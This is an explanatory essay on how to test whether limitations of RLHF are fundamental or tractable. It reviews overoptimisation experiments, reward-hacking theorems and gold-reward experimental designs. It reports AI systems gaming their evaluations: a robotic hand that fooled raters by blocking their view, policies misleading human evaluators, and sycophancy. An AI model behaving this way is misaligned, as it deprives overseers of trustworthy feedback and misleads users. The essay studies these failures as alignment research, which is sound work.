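# How to test whether a limitation of RLHF is fundamental or tractable

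## RLHF and the distinction between fundamental and tractable limitations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, now usually a large language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it because the qualities they want from a chatbot are hard to write down as a formula, but a person who sees two answers can often tell which is better. Paul Christiano and colleagues gave the method its present form in 2017, in work on games and simulated robots, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta later made it a standard part of building their chatbots.

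Models trained with RLHF have still invented facts, flattered their users and given in to adversarial prompts. Such failures could come from the way developers have carried out RLHF so far, or from the method itself. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) calls a limitation tractable if better practice within RLHF can reasonably address it, and fundamental if only a method other than RLHF could fully overcome it. The distinction matters to developers because spending money on data and raters may fix a tractable failure but can at best reduce a fundamental one, which then requires some other safeguard as well.

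### The three steps

RLHF training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text. Developers have usually already fine-tuned this model on answers that people wrote. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain the rest of the process with one comparison from the public dataset PRISM.

First, developers collect comparisons. In the example, two models answer the question of who is president of South Africa. One says "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at its last update, and recommends checking a recent source. The rater (a person or a substitute model that judges outputs to produce training feedback) prefers the second answer. The next step uses only this preference, not the rater's reasons for it.

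Second, developers fit a reward model. This is typically a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number, a score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

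Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5 (invented numbers). It assigns a probability of $\sigma(1.5)$, or about 82%, to the rater's actual choice, the Ramaphosa answer. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible across the whole dataset. Adding ten points to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the scores only have meaning relative to each other.

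Third, developers optimise the policy, which is the name for the language model in training. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective usually includes a penalty for straying from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

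Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers. The coefficient $\tau$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. Developers often repeat the three steps several times, with new comparisons of the updated policy's answers.

In the South African example, the preferred answer is correct, but it is also longer, more courteous and more hedged, so a reward model could fit this comparison by rewarding any of those traits. Other comparisons will rule out some of the wrong explanations, but only where raters' choices contradict them. A rater who doesn't know who governs South Africa might have picked the same answer for its style.

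### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimisation

Training maximises the proxy reward, which is the score from the learned reward model. The gold reward is the standard that an experimenter treats as the truth and hides from training. Measuring gold reward with human raters takes many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers held back a tenth of these for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores.

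Gold reward at first rose along with proxy reward, then fell while proxy reward kept rising. This second phase is called overoptimisation.

Gao and colleagues found it with reinforcement learning and also with a much simpler procedure, best-of-N, which leaves the model's weights alone: draw N answers and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. To say how hard they had optimised, they measured the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and treated it as a resource to spend. A KL budget is a limit on that spending. For best-of-N the cost has an exact formula,

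$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

so that choosing among 4 answers costs about 0.6 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), choosing among 1,000 costs about 5.9, and choosing among 60,000 costs about 10. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted gold reward with two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

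The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures the real improvement per unit of distance early on, and $\beta$ measures how quickly exploitation of the proxy's errors reduces that improvement. Setting the derivative of the first curve to zero puts the highest gold reward at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance the gold reward is back to its starting value, and beyond it the policy is worse than with no optimisation. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, which makes the fit more convincing than if they had chosen the curve after seeing all the data. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-N for a comparable effect, so KL values can only be compared within one method.

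The related term "reward hacking" describes the behaviour of a policy that earns high proxy reward in ways its designers did not want. Casper and colleagues recount a case in which raters watched two-dimensional renderings of a robotic hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same on screen as moving towards the object.

The robotic hand also shows a limit of experiments that use a synthetic gold standard. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, the gold model is right by definition, so the experiment measures only how far the proxy departs from it. The people judging the robotic hand were wrong, so a reward model that reproduced their judgements perfectly would have rewarded the same trick. Much of the argument about fundamental limitations concerns this gap between what raters approve of and what is actually good.

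### How Casper and colleagues sorted the problems

The survey groups problems by where they arise: in human feedback, in the reward model, in the policy, or in training the last two together. In their Appendix B the researchers go through 23 problems and give each a label and a reason. Thirteen come out as tractable and ten as fundamental. The reasons run from a single short sentence to about three. These five entries are fairly representative:

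| Problem | Label | Reason in Appendix B, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Some raters have harmful biases and opinions | Tractable | Developers can study and improve how they select and train raters |
| Raters make simple mistakes for lack of time, attention or care | Tractable (marginal) | Mistakes will never disappear entirely, but better working conditions and quality checks address them |
| People cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Human cognitive capacity is limited, and a solution would have to stop using human feedback in the way RLHF does |
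| People can be misled, so a policy can game their evaluations | Fundamental | Human fallibility will never disappear entirely, especially under optimisation pressure from the policy |
| Optimising an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking | Fundamental | As long as the reward model is imperfect, reinforcement learning may exploit it |

Some of these arguments are good, but none of the 23 entries reports an experiment that tests its label. The survey's main text does cite experiments, mostly as evidence that a problem occurs. For example, to show that raters struggle with difficult tasks, it cites a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which raters missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries despite having unlimited time. The study is evidence that extra time alone doesn't solve the problem, but it doesn't show whether different raters, or the same raters with better tools,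 would still fail.

### Why the sorting is open to dispute

Casper and colleagues call the distinction between fundamental and tractable limitations "soft" and describe five of their 23 entries as marginal. They label two of the five tractable (raters' simple mistakes and the policy's vulnerability to adversarial attack) and three fundamental (the difficulty of capturing one person's values in a reward function, the misgeneralisation of reward models, and that of policies).

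Some of the reasoning could support either label. Two entries in the table start from the premise that people will always make errors, yet one is labelled fundamental and the other tractable. The difference is that training steers a policy towards the rater errors that increase its reward, whereas carelessness only adds noise. This distinction is reasonable, but it is an empirical claim about how much optimisation pressure exploits a given weakness in raters. The label for adversarial attacks is harder to reconcile with it. Attackers also search for weaknesses, and certified robustness against practical attacks has, by the paper's own account, proved intractable so far, yet the problem is labelled tractable because robust optimisation techniques exist.

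The survey's main text lists reward models' tendency to generalise badly, even from correctly labelled data, as a tractable problem, but Appendix B lists it as fundamental, whether through a slip or a change of mind between drafts. Going by the main text, 14 problems would be tractable and 9 fundamental. The appendix's reason is that a finite sample can never perfectly represent an unlimited range of cases, and that conditions in deployment always differ from those in training. It gives the same argument, word for word, for policies. Both points are true of anything that learns from examples, so they give little reason to expect a replacement for RLHF to do better.

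The entry on human diversity shows this difficulty more clearly. A single reward function cannot represent a society whose members want different things. The paper calls this problem fundamental, but adds that it is a limitation of AI alignment in general and not of RLHF in particular. It defines a fundamental problem as one that calls for a different method, yet no change of training method would settle whose wishes should prevail. The label therefore covers both failures that another method might fix and failures that perhaps no method can, and only the first kind is a reason to move away from RLHF.

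Sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, whether stated or implied, appears under both tractable and fundamental limitations. "Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" mentions it under the harmful biases of raters, a tractable problem, because a policy can learn to pander to those biases. The paper also lists it under two problems it calls fundamental, that people can be misled and that reinforcement learning agents tend to seek power. It describes the extent to which RLHF causes sycophancy in the first place as unclear, a question that later experiments address. Because one behaviour can have both tractable and fundamental causes, anyone asking whether sycophancy is fundamental has to say which cause they mean.

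The largest obstacle to testing the labels is the definition of a fundamental problem. According to the paper, better methodology can alleviate even some fundamental problems, though they "cannot be fully solved by RLHF". Suppose a developer hires better raters and a failure rate drops from 40% to 10%. Someone who thinks the failure is fundamental can point to the remaining 10%, and someone who thinks it is tractable can expect further improvements to remove that too. Improvement alone therefore refutes neither label. A persistent failure doesn't refute the tractable label either, since the right practice may not have been tried. Whether a limitation is fundamental also depends on which methods still count as RLHF.

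### What later writers made of the list

In January 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later became one of the survey's authors, published an earlier list, *Compendium of problems with RLHF*. He opened it by doubting his own arrangement, saying that he wanted to reduce the problems to two or three main ones but was too confused to do it. In the comments on *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, the forum post that announced the survey, one of the survey's authors said that they had paid attention to Segerie's post when designing the paper. Readers there asked about the transparency proposals and missing citations but commented little on the sorting of limitations into fundamental and tractable.

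The list seems to have drawn little criticism since. The survey was presented as a poster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The conference listing, which gives the authors in a different order (Rando, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has nearly the same abstract and no revised list. The closest to a criticism comes from Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024). In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, they restate the distinction accurately, then stress that it covers only the technical side of training and not how people interact with the finished systems. Their own case against RLHF as a route to safety rests largely on what the list leaves out, such as the vagueness of "helpful, honest and harmless" as goals and the institutions around a deployed system. They don't argue that any entry is mislabelled.

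The distinction has changed as others have repeated it. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes the survey as contrasting tractable problems of reward modelling with irreducible limits of human evaluators. The survey's Appendix B is closer to the opposite, since it classifies four of the five reward-model problems as fundamental and six of the ten problems with human feedback as tractable.

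### Candidate signatures

Appendix B is best read as 23 hypotheses. Testing one of them calls for signatures, meaning patterns of measurements that are more probable if a limitation is of one kind than if it is of the other. A signature shifts the odds without proving anything. If a pattern is four times as likely under a fundamental limitation as under a tractable one, then seeing it multiplies the odds of "fundamental" by four, and someone who started out very sceptical may reasonably stay sceptical. Casper and colleagues propose no such tests, but their reasons suggest where to look:

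- With more preference data, a tractable failure should keep shrinking, while a fundamental one should level off at a floor above zero.
- With more skilled, better-informed or better-equipped raters, a tractable failure should largely disappear, while a fundamental one should outlast the best raters available.
- As models grow and raters stay the same, a tractable failure should hold steady or shrink, while a fundamental one should grow.
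- Under a series of targeted fixes, a tractable failure should keep yielding, while a fundamental one should yield less each time or at a rising cost elsewhere.
- After a fix, a tractable failure should stay away on held-out tests, while a fundamental one should return in another form.

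## Stating a limitation so that evidence can count against it

A signature can shift the odds between "fundamental" and "tractable" only if both claims are definite. "RLHF cannot cure sycophancy" is too vague, because someone who believes it can dismiss any apparent fix by replying that the method was no longer RLHF, that the experimenters measured the wrong behaviour, or that a few failures remain. Experimenters can rule out these replies by deciding in advance which methods count as RLHF, what they will measure, and how rare failures must become before they call sycophancy solved.

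### Which methods still count as RLHF

Casper and colleagues use "RLHF" for methods that combine the three steps described above, with people supplying the evaluations. Liu and colleagues define it much more broadly and treat feedback from AI systems and automatically checked rewards as extensions of RLHF. Changing the definition changes what counts as a different method, so it can reclassify a fundamental limitation as tractable without any new evidence.

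The table shows whether four practices fall within each of three possible boundaries of RLHF. If one of these practices is the only cure for a failure, that failure is tractable under the boundaries marked "yes" for that practice and fundamental under those marked "no".

| Practice | Narrow boundary: people judge the answers | Middle boundary: a model may judge them by human-derived criteria | Wide boundary: any reward that people designed |
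|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted raters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI-written feedback | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rubrics | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automatically checked rewards | No | No | Yes |

With AI-assisted raters, an AI system points out possible errors and a person decides which answer is better. The person's choice trains the reward model, so this is RLHF even under the narrow boundary. If an AI critic helped raters like those in the summarisation study by Saunders and colleagues find nearly all the critical errors, their failure to catch these errors would be tractable, contrary to the label in Appendix B. But a rater who accepts every suggestion unread contributes no judgement, and the method is then effectively AI feedback. Experimenters can test for this by planting wrong suggestions and counting how often raters overrule them.

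AI-written feedback replaces the human rater with a model that compares answers, usually by following principles that people wrote. This would fix any failure caused by tired or hurried raters. Under the narrow boundary, however, it would count as a different method, so carelessness would oddly become a fundamental limitation if nothing else fixed it. The case is borderline if developers trained the judging model itself with RLHF, because human judgements of answers would still enter the process indirectly.

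A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, such as "names the current president" and "gives the date of the information". People write the list beforehand, and a model checks each answer against it. This reduces inconsistency between raters, but if the writers forget a criterion, no answer is checked for it.

Automatically checked rewards don't use a model of human preferences. Instead, a program compares a mathematical answer with a known solution or runs code against tests, though people still supplied the solution or wrote the tests. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) distinguish human influence through the target attached to each task from human influence through a reusable evaluator that has learned from human judgements. They note that no automatic check exists for creative writing, open-ended questions and many tasks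 for AI agents. A fix that works for arithmetic may therefore be unavailable for advice about a divorce, so any conclusion about whether a limitation is fundamental or tractable has to name the kind of task.

Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels. In the first, people judge individual answers. In the second, reusable evaluators apply human criteria. In the third, rewards arrive without human evaluation, and in the fourth, models also generate their own tasks and environments. The fifth is an idealised system in which all of these develop together. Even at that level, people have supplied objectives, data, tools or safety constraints. This is a problem for the wide boundary, because if any reward that people designed counts as RLHF, almost any fix that uses reinforcement learning does too, and hardly any limitation could be fundamental.

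The narrow boundary is the most informative for a developer deciding whether to pay for more and better human judgements. Applied too literally, it also excludes Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. That exclusion makes little sense when the failure starts with the raters, because DPO learns from the same mistaken choices, but DPO might count as a different method when the failure is in the reward model, such as rewarding length. Experimenters can therefore name the part of RLHF they hold responsible and count a method as "no longer RLHF" only if it replaces that part.

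### What to measure

"Sycophancy" could mean how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, or how often it praises bad work, and a fix for one may not reduce the other. Even for a single behaviour, the conclusion depends on the baseline. Suppose a pretrained model gives in to 30% of mistaken objections, ordinary RLHF raises this to 40%, and RLHF with better raters brings it back to 30%. Better raters have removed the sycophancy that RLHF added, but none of what was there before. The remaining 30% still counts as part of the limitation, because the definition of a fundamental limitation concerns what RLHF can overcome, whether or not RLHF caused it.

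The choice of prompts can change the answer as much as the choice of behaviour. A model that fails on one ordinary prompt in a thousand may fail almost every time against an attacker who keeps trying. For any intervention, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models go wrong, suggests asking which objective the developers optimised, how they checked that it represents the real target, and under which changes of conditions they tested the result. These questions are most useful before the experiment, because someone who answers them afterwards can pick the prompts that support the verdict they favour.

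### Eliminated, or rare enough

Whether a limitation counts as fundamental or tractable can depend entirely on the definition of "solved". If "solved" means eliminated, even raters' careless mistakes, which Casper and colleagues call tractable, are a fundamental limitation.

No experiment can show that a failure has been eliminated. If a model produces no failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about $3/n$. Seeing no failures in 3,000 prompts is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.1%, or 10,000 failures a day if the model gives ten million answers a day. It is much easier to test whether the rate is below a stated tolerance. For example, about 300 trials without a failure are enough to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

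The tolerable failure rate depends on the harm. A rate of one in a hundred is a nuisance for flattering restaurant reviews but unacceptable for wrong drug doses. There also needs to be a limit on what else may get worse, since a model can avoid ever agreeing with a mistaken user by refusing every question. A reasonable limit is a fixed maximum drop in helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

### Floors, and why short ranges mislead

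The argument about whether a failure will keep shrinking becomes clearer with an equation. Let $x$ be the amount of some resource, such as the number of comparisons, and let $E(x)$ be the failure rate:

$$E(x) = F + A\,x^{-a}$$

The term $A\,x^{-a}$ shrinks towards zero as $x$ grows, at a speed that depends on $a$. The floor $F$ is the failure rate that would remain with unlimited $x$. A claim that more data will eliminate the failure is a claim that $F = 0$. If failure rates up to $T$ are acceptable, more data can solve the problem only when $F$ is below $T$.

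The difficulty is that experimenters observe $E(x)$ over a limited range and have to infer $F$. Take two invented curves, one with a floor of 5% and one with no floor:

$$E_1(x) = 0.05 + 0.45\,x^{-0.3}, \qquad E_2(x) = 0.5\,x^{-0.24}$$

| $x$ | Floor of 5% ($E_1$) | No floor ($E_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 27.6% | 28.8% |
| 100 | 16.3% | 16.6% |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.7% | 1.8% |

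Between $x = 1$ and $x = 1{,}000$, the curves stay within about 1.2 percentage points of each other. If one unit of $x$ is a thousand comparisons, this range ends at a million comparisons, which is already a large experiment. With 1,000 test prompts at each point, the standard error of a measured failure rate is between about 0.9 and 1.6 points, so sampling noise alone could hide the difference. But at a billion comparisons, one failure rate is three times the other.

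Using 10,000 test prompts at each point would reduce the standard error to between 0.3 and 0.5 points, and an experimenter could begin to see that $E_1$ flattens on a graph with logarithmic axes while $E_2$ stays straight. But the experimenter has to estimate $F$, $A$ and $a$ together, and a slightly different exponent can have nearly the same effect on the curve as a small floor. Variation between training runs also adds noise. The experiment would therefore give a range of plausible floors, which may well include zero.

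Setting a tolerance often makes the question easier. If 10% is acceptable, both curves reach it, $E_2$ at about 820 units and $E_1$ at about 1,500, and the dispute over the floor hardly matters. If the tolerance is 5%, $E_2$ reaches it at about 15,000 units and $E_1$ never does. If it is 1%, $E_2$ needs about 12 million units, or 12 billion comparisons. Nobody is likely to collect that many, so even a failure with no floor may be impractical to reduce to the tolerance. A claim of tractability should therefore include a budget.

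A floor also depends on which resource the experimenter varied. If raters share mistakes, adding comparisons would eventually reach a floor because the new comparisons would repeat those mistakes, but better-informed raters might lower it. $F$ in the equation would then depend on rater quality. The same failure could have a different floor when the experimenter varies model size or the number of training rounds. Evidence for a floor in one resource supports the claim that more of that resource won't be enough, but a fundamental limitation would have to persist when developers improve all the resources that RLHF allows.

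With these choices made, a claim about sycophancy might read (the numbers are again invented): "If people judge every comparison, with or without AI assistance, and trained raters provide up to a million comparisons, every policy will either abandon correct answers on at least 2% of the held-out prompts or lose more than one point on its helpfulness score." A single policy trained under these conditions that avoids both outcomes would refute the claim. The corresponding claim that the limitation is tractable is that some policy will avoid both within the same budget. Repeated failures of competent attempts would count against that claim, but less decisively, because the attempts may have missed a good method.

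### What proofs contribute

A claim that no version of RLHF can succeed covers versions that nobody has tried, so testing versions one at a time can never establish it. A proof can cover them all if its premises hold. But some proofs establish only that a failure rate or a loss is above zero. That settles the matter if "solved" means "eliminated", but it does little to show whether the rate or loss can be brought below a given tolerance.

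#### Rewards that no policy can exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make the true result worse. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the reward functions rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under reward function $i$. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change of plan raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner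 would prefer two clean rooms to one.

The robot has eight fixed plans. A language model assigns probabilities to answers, and training can adjust them by small amounts. For sets of policies like this (technically, any set that contains an open set), Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

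A proxy reward can rank answers in the same order as the true reward and still rank policies differently. Suppose that answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0. A policy that always gives B averages 0.5 on the true reward and 0.4 on the proxy. A policy that gives A 45% of the time and C the rest of the time averages 0.45 on both. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher, so this pair of rewards is hackable.

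But the harm in this example is tiny. The mixture loses 0.05 of true reward, and a policy that fully maximises the proxy will always give A, the best answer by either measure. The theorem shows that a reversal exists, but it doesn't bound the reversal's size or show that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. They suggest adding a tolerance, so that a reversal counts only if the true rewards differ by more than some $\varepsilon$.

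*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, sets a tolerance differently. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and calls the proxy hackable only if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that a proxy repaired with feedback is not hackable in this sense, though the same proxy could easily be hackable under the stricter definition. Someone who cites "a proof that learned rewards are hackable" therefore needs to say which definition the proof used.

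The strict theorem can still apply when training is restricted. Skalse and colleagues show that it holds for policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy, and for policies that are nearly deterministic. It also holds under a KL budget if the starting model gives every answer some probability, because even a small budget allows slight changes to all the probabilities. Only some smaller sets of policies are exempt. For any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

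Experiments can test whether real training passes through harmful reversals, which the theorem does not settle. With a gold reward, an experimenter can measure how far true performance falls and after how much optimisation. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. This result is better evidence about the practical danger than the theorem, under which nearly any imperfect proxy would count as hackable in all nine.

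#### What infinite comparisons leave undetermined

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much unlimited data, such as comparisons, could reveal about the true reward. They treat the remaining ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

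Noisy raters are more informative than perfectly consistent ones because how often they choose an answer depends on how much better it is. In the example with three answers, a rater who always picks the better answer would make the same choices under the true reward as under the proxy, so no number of comparisons could tell the two rewards apart. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model would instead prefer A to B about 62% of the time under the true reward and about 65% under the proxy, a difference that would become detectable with enough repetitions.

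If these noisy comparisons cover every possible fragment of behaviour, they determine the reward of everything that can happen in the training environment. Comparisons of complete episodes determine the reward less fully, but they still determine which policies are optimal in that environment. But consistent, noiseless comparisons can leave even the optimal policy undetermined when outcomes are partly random.

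For the floor model, this is mostly favourable to RLHF. Ambiguity alone creates no floor in the environment where the comparisons came from, provided that raters behave as modelled and the learner has unlimited data and finds the best policy. A measured floor there would suggest that one of these assumptions has failed. Raters may make systematic errors, the reward model may be unable to represent what they want, or the optimiser may get stuck.

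The guarantee does not extend to a changed environment. Comparisons provide no information about events that could not occur in training, so the learned reward for such events depends on how the reward model happens to generalise. The problem is worse for demonstrations and several other kinds of data, where Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the same action has different consequences in training and deployment. Their result assumes that reward can depend on the state that follows an action. It doesn't quantify the harm from an arbitrary reward, which could be disastrous or negligible.

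Researchers can test two of the premises experimentally. They can ask many raters the same question and check whether the raters' choice frequencies fit the Bradley-Terry curve. They can also train a reward model on one kind of task, such as answering questions, and use it on another, such as operating software, while measuring gold reward on both. The theorems don't address the separate problem of finite data.

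#### A trilemma for RLHF

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that no RLHF system can simultaneously be representative of diverse human values, computationally tractable, and robust to attacks and changed conditions. They call this the Alignment Trilemma. (*EvalSafetyGap* uses the same name for a different set of three properties, and explicitly presents it as a checklist, not an impossibility result.) According to their abstract, the number of operations needed to achieve high representativeness and robustness for a global population grows as $2^{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of context.

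The argument is weaker than the abstract suggests. The paper states its result informally and sketches the reasoning, but doesn't fully prove the exponential bound. Its definitions also don't fit its conclusions well. A policy counts as representative if its estimated value is within $\varepsilon$ of the population's *average* valuation. A policy can meet this standard while ignoring a minority completely, and the average isn't especially hard to estimate. For one fixed policy and valuations between 0 and 1, about 18,000 randomly chosen people are enough to get within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the population. Learning a good policy would take more data, but the definition doesn't require that amount to grow with the world's population.

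Robustness has a similar problem. It is defined as acceptable performance with high probability over randomly drawn disturbances, but the argument that the task is intractable is based on the worst possible disturbance. Sahoo and colleagues admit that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the difficulty in particular settings and that they offer no empirical validation. They also estimate that current systems are far from the theoretical limit, with "vast room for improvement".

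As it stands, the trilemma is better read as a set of hypotheses. One is that when developers broaden the pool of raters, corrupting about 5% of the annotations destroys robustness. An experimenter could train reward models on broad and narrow pools, corrupt 5% of each dataset and compare the results. A second experiment could vary the number of groups represented and test whether robustness still falls when the budget grows as well. Even a complete proof of the exponential bound would establish only the resources needed for a joint guarantee, not how badly a system built with feasible resources must behave.

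#### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closest to bounding the size of the harm. They consider an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed proxy reward based on outcomes. The true reward of each outcome lies between −1 and 1. The agent's performance is catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold $V^{\dagger}$. This threshold lies between what the agent would achieve by pursuing an essentially arbitrary goal and $V_0$, the value of the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. They liken $V_0$ to the situation before anyone deploys an AI system.

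Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy $\hat r$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$ if performance is to stay above the threshold:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

$\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward that results when the agent pursues the best goal chosen in ignorance. $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The divergence between the two coins grows as safe outcomes become rarer. $p_{\text{att}}$ is an upper limit on the probability that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. It matters because any safe outcome the designer has described may be unattainable, so the designer needs to have described a long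 list of alternatives.

With a threshold of 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$ and $p_{\text{att}}$ of one in a million (invented numbers), the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A pairwise choice supplies at most one bit, so a designer using only comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them, which is a lot but not obviously impossible. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger totals by assuming that safe outcomes are much rarer. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is a full record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest, for illustration, that specifying one might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. The bound also counts information from every source, and a reward model built on a pretrained language model already contains a good deal of information about what people want.

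The theorem shows that the harm is large if its premises hold, so those premises deserve more scrutiny than the premises of a theorem showing only that the harm is not zero. It assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so judging one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A reward model that predicts people's choices between unseen answers better than chance is direct evidence against this. Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem and prove a second version, in which the agent generalises perfectly within known groups of outcomes and not at all between them. They argue that the bound can remain just as large, but this requires outcomes in the same group to be attainable or unattainable together. Experiments on how far reward models generalise could show whether this all-or-nothing generalisation is even roughly right for text.

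The assumption of a perfect optimiser is also open to challenge. Another theorem in the paper shows that with even a little information about the true reward, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation do better than $V_0$, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. This fits the rise and fall of gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured, and limiting optimisation is roughly the purpose of a KL penalty or early stopping. The paper's conclusion adds that developers usually deploy models with fixed weights, which don't explicitly optimise anything once deployed, and leaves the safety of such models to future work.

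The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and this premise matters most for classifying RLHF. Marklund and colleagues list continued feedback as a possible remedy, because the designer can then correct the proxy after seeing what the agent does. Developers who collect new comparisons of each updated policy's answers already do a version of this, and it remains RLHF under the narrow boundary. An experimenter could give two training runs the same number of comparisons, collecting them all at the start in one run and over several rounds in the other, and then optimise both policies equally hard. If gold reward collapses only in the run with all its comparisons collected at the start, the theorem describes a limitation of one way of doing RLHF, and better practice can address it.

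## Measuring the true failure rate and finding the stage that causes it

To test whether gold reward collapses or a policy abandons correct answers on more than 2% of prompts, an experimenter needs a standard of truth that was not used in training. The raters' own judgements can't be that standard if the experimenter suspects the raters are mistaken. There are four common ways to get such a standard, and each misses certain kinds of error, so the choice determines which limitations an experiment can test.

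### A large reward model plays the human

In the gold-reward experiments of Gao and colleagues, the model that stood in for human annotators added no noise: it always labeled the answer it scored higher as the better one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the design with openly available models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences replaced the annotators, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time, the paper also tested a version with 25% of the labels flipped.

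Random label flips make the task harder, but they mostly cancel out across raters. If five raters judge the same pair and each is independently wrong 25% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. With 25 raters, it is wrong about 0.3% of the time. If all the raters prefer a confident wrong answer for the same reason, the majority is wrong no matter how many raters there are.

Gao and colleagues name the absence of rater errors as the main limitation of their work. Because the simulated rater can't be wrong, the design can expose failures that come from finite data or an imperfect reward model rather than human error. But if a failure disappears with enough synthetic data, that isn't evidence against the claims that people can't evaluate difficult tasks or that a policy can mislead them, because no people took part. The gold and proxy models may also share blind spots. Gao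 and colleagues warn that reward models correlate with each other, which could make a proxy look more accurate than it would against real people.

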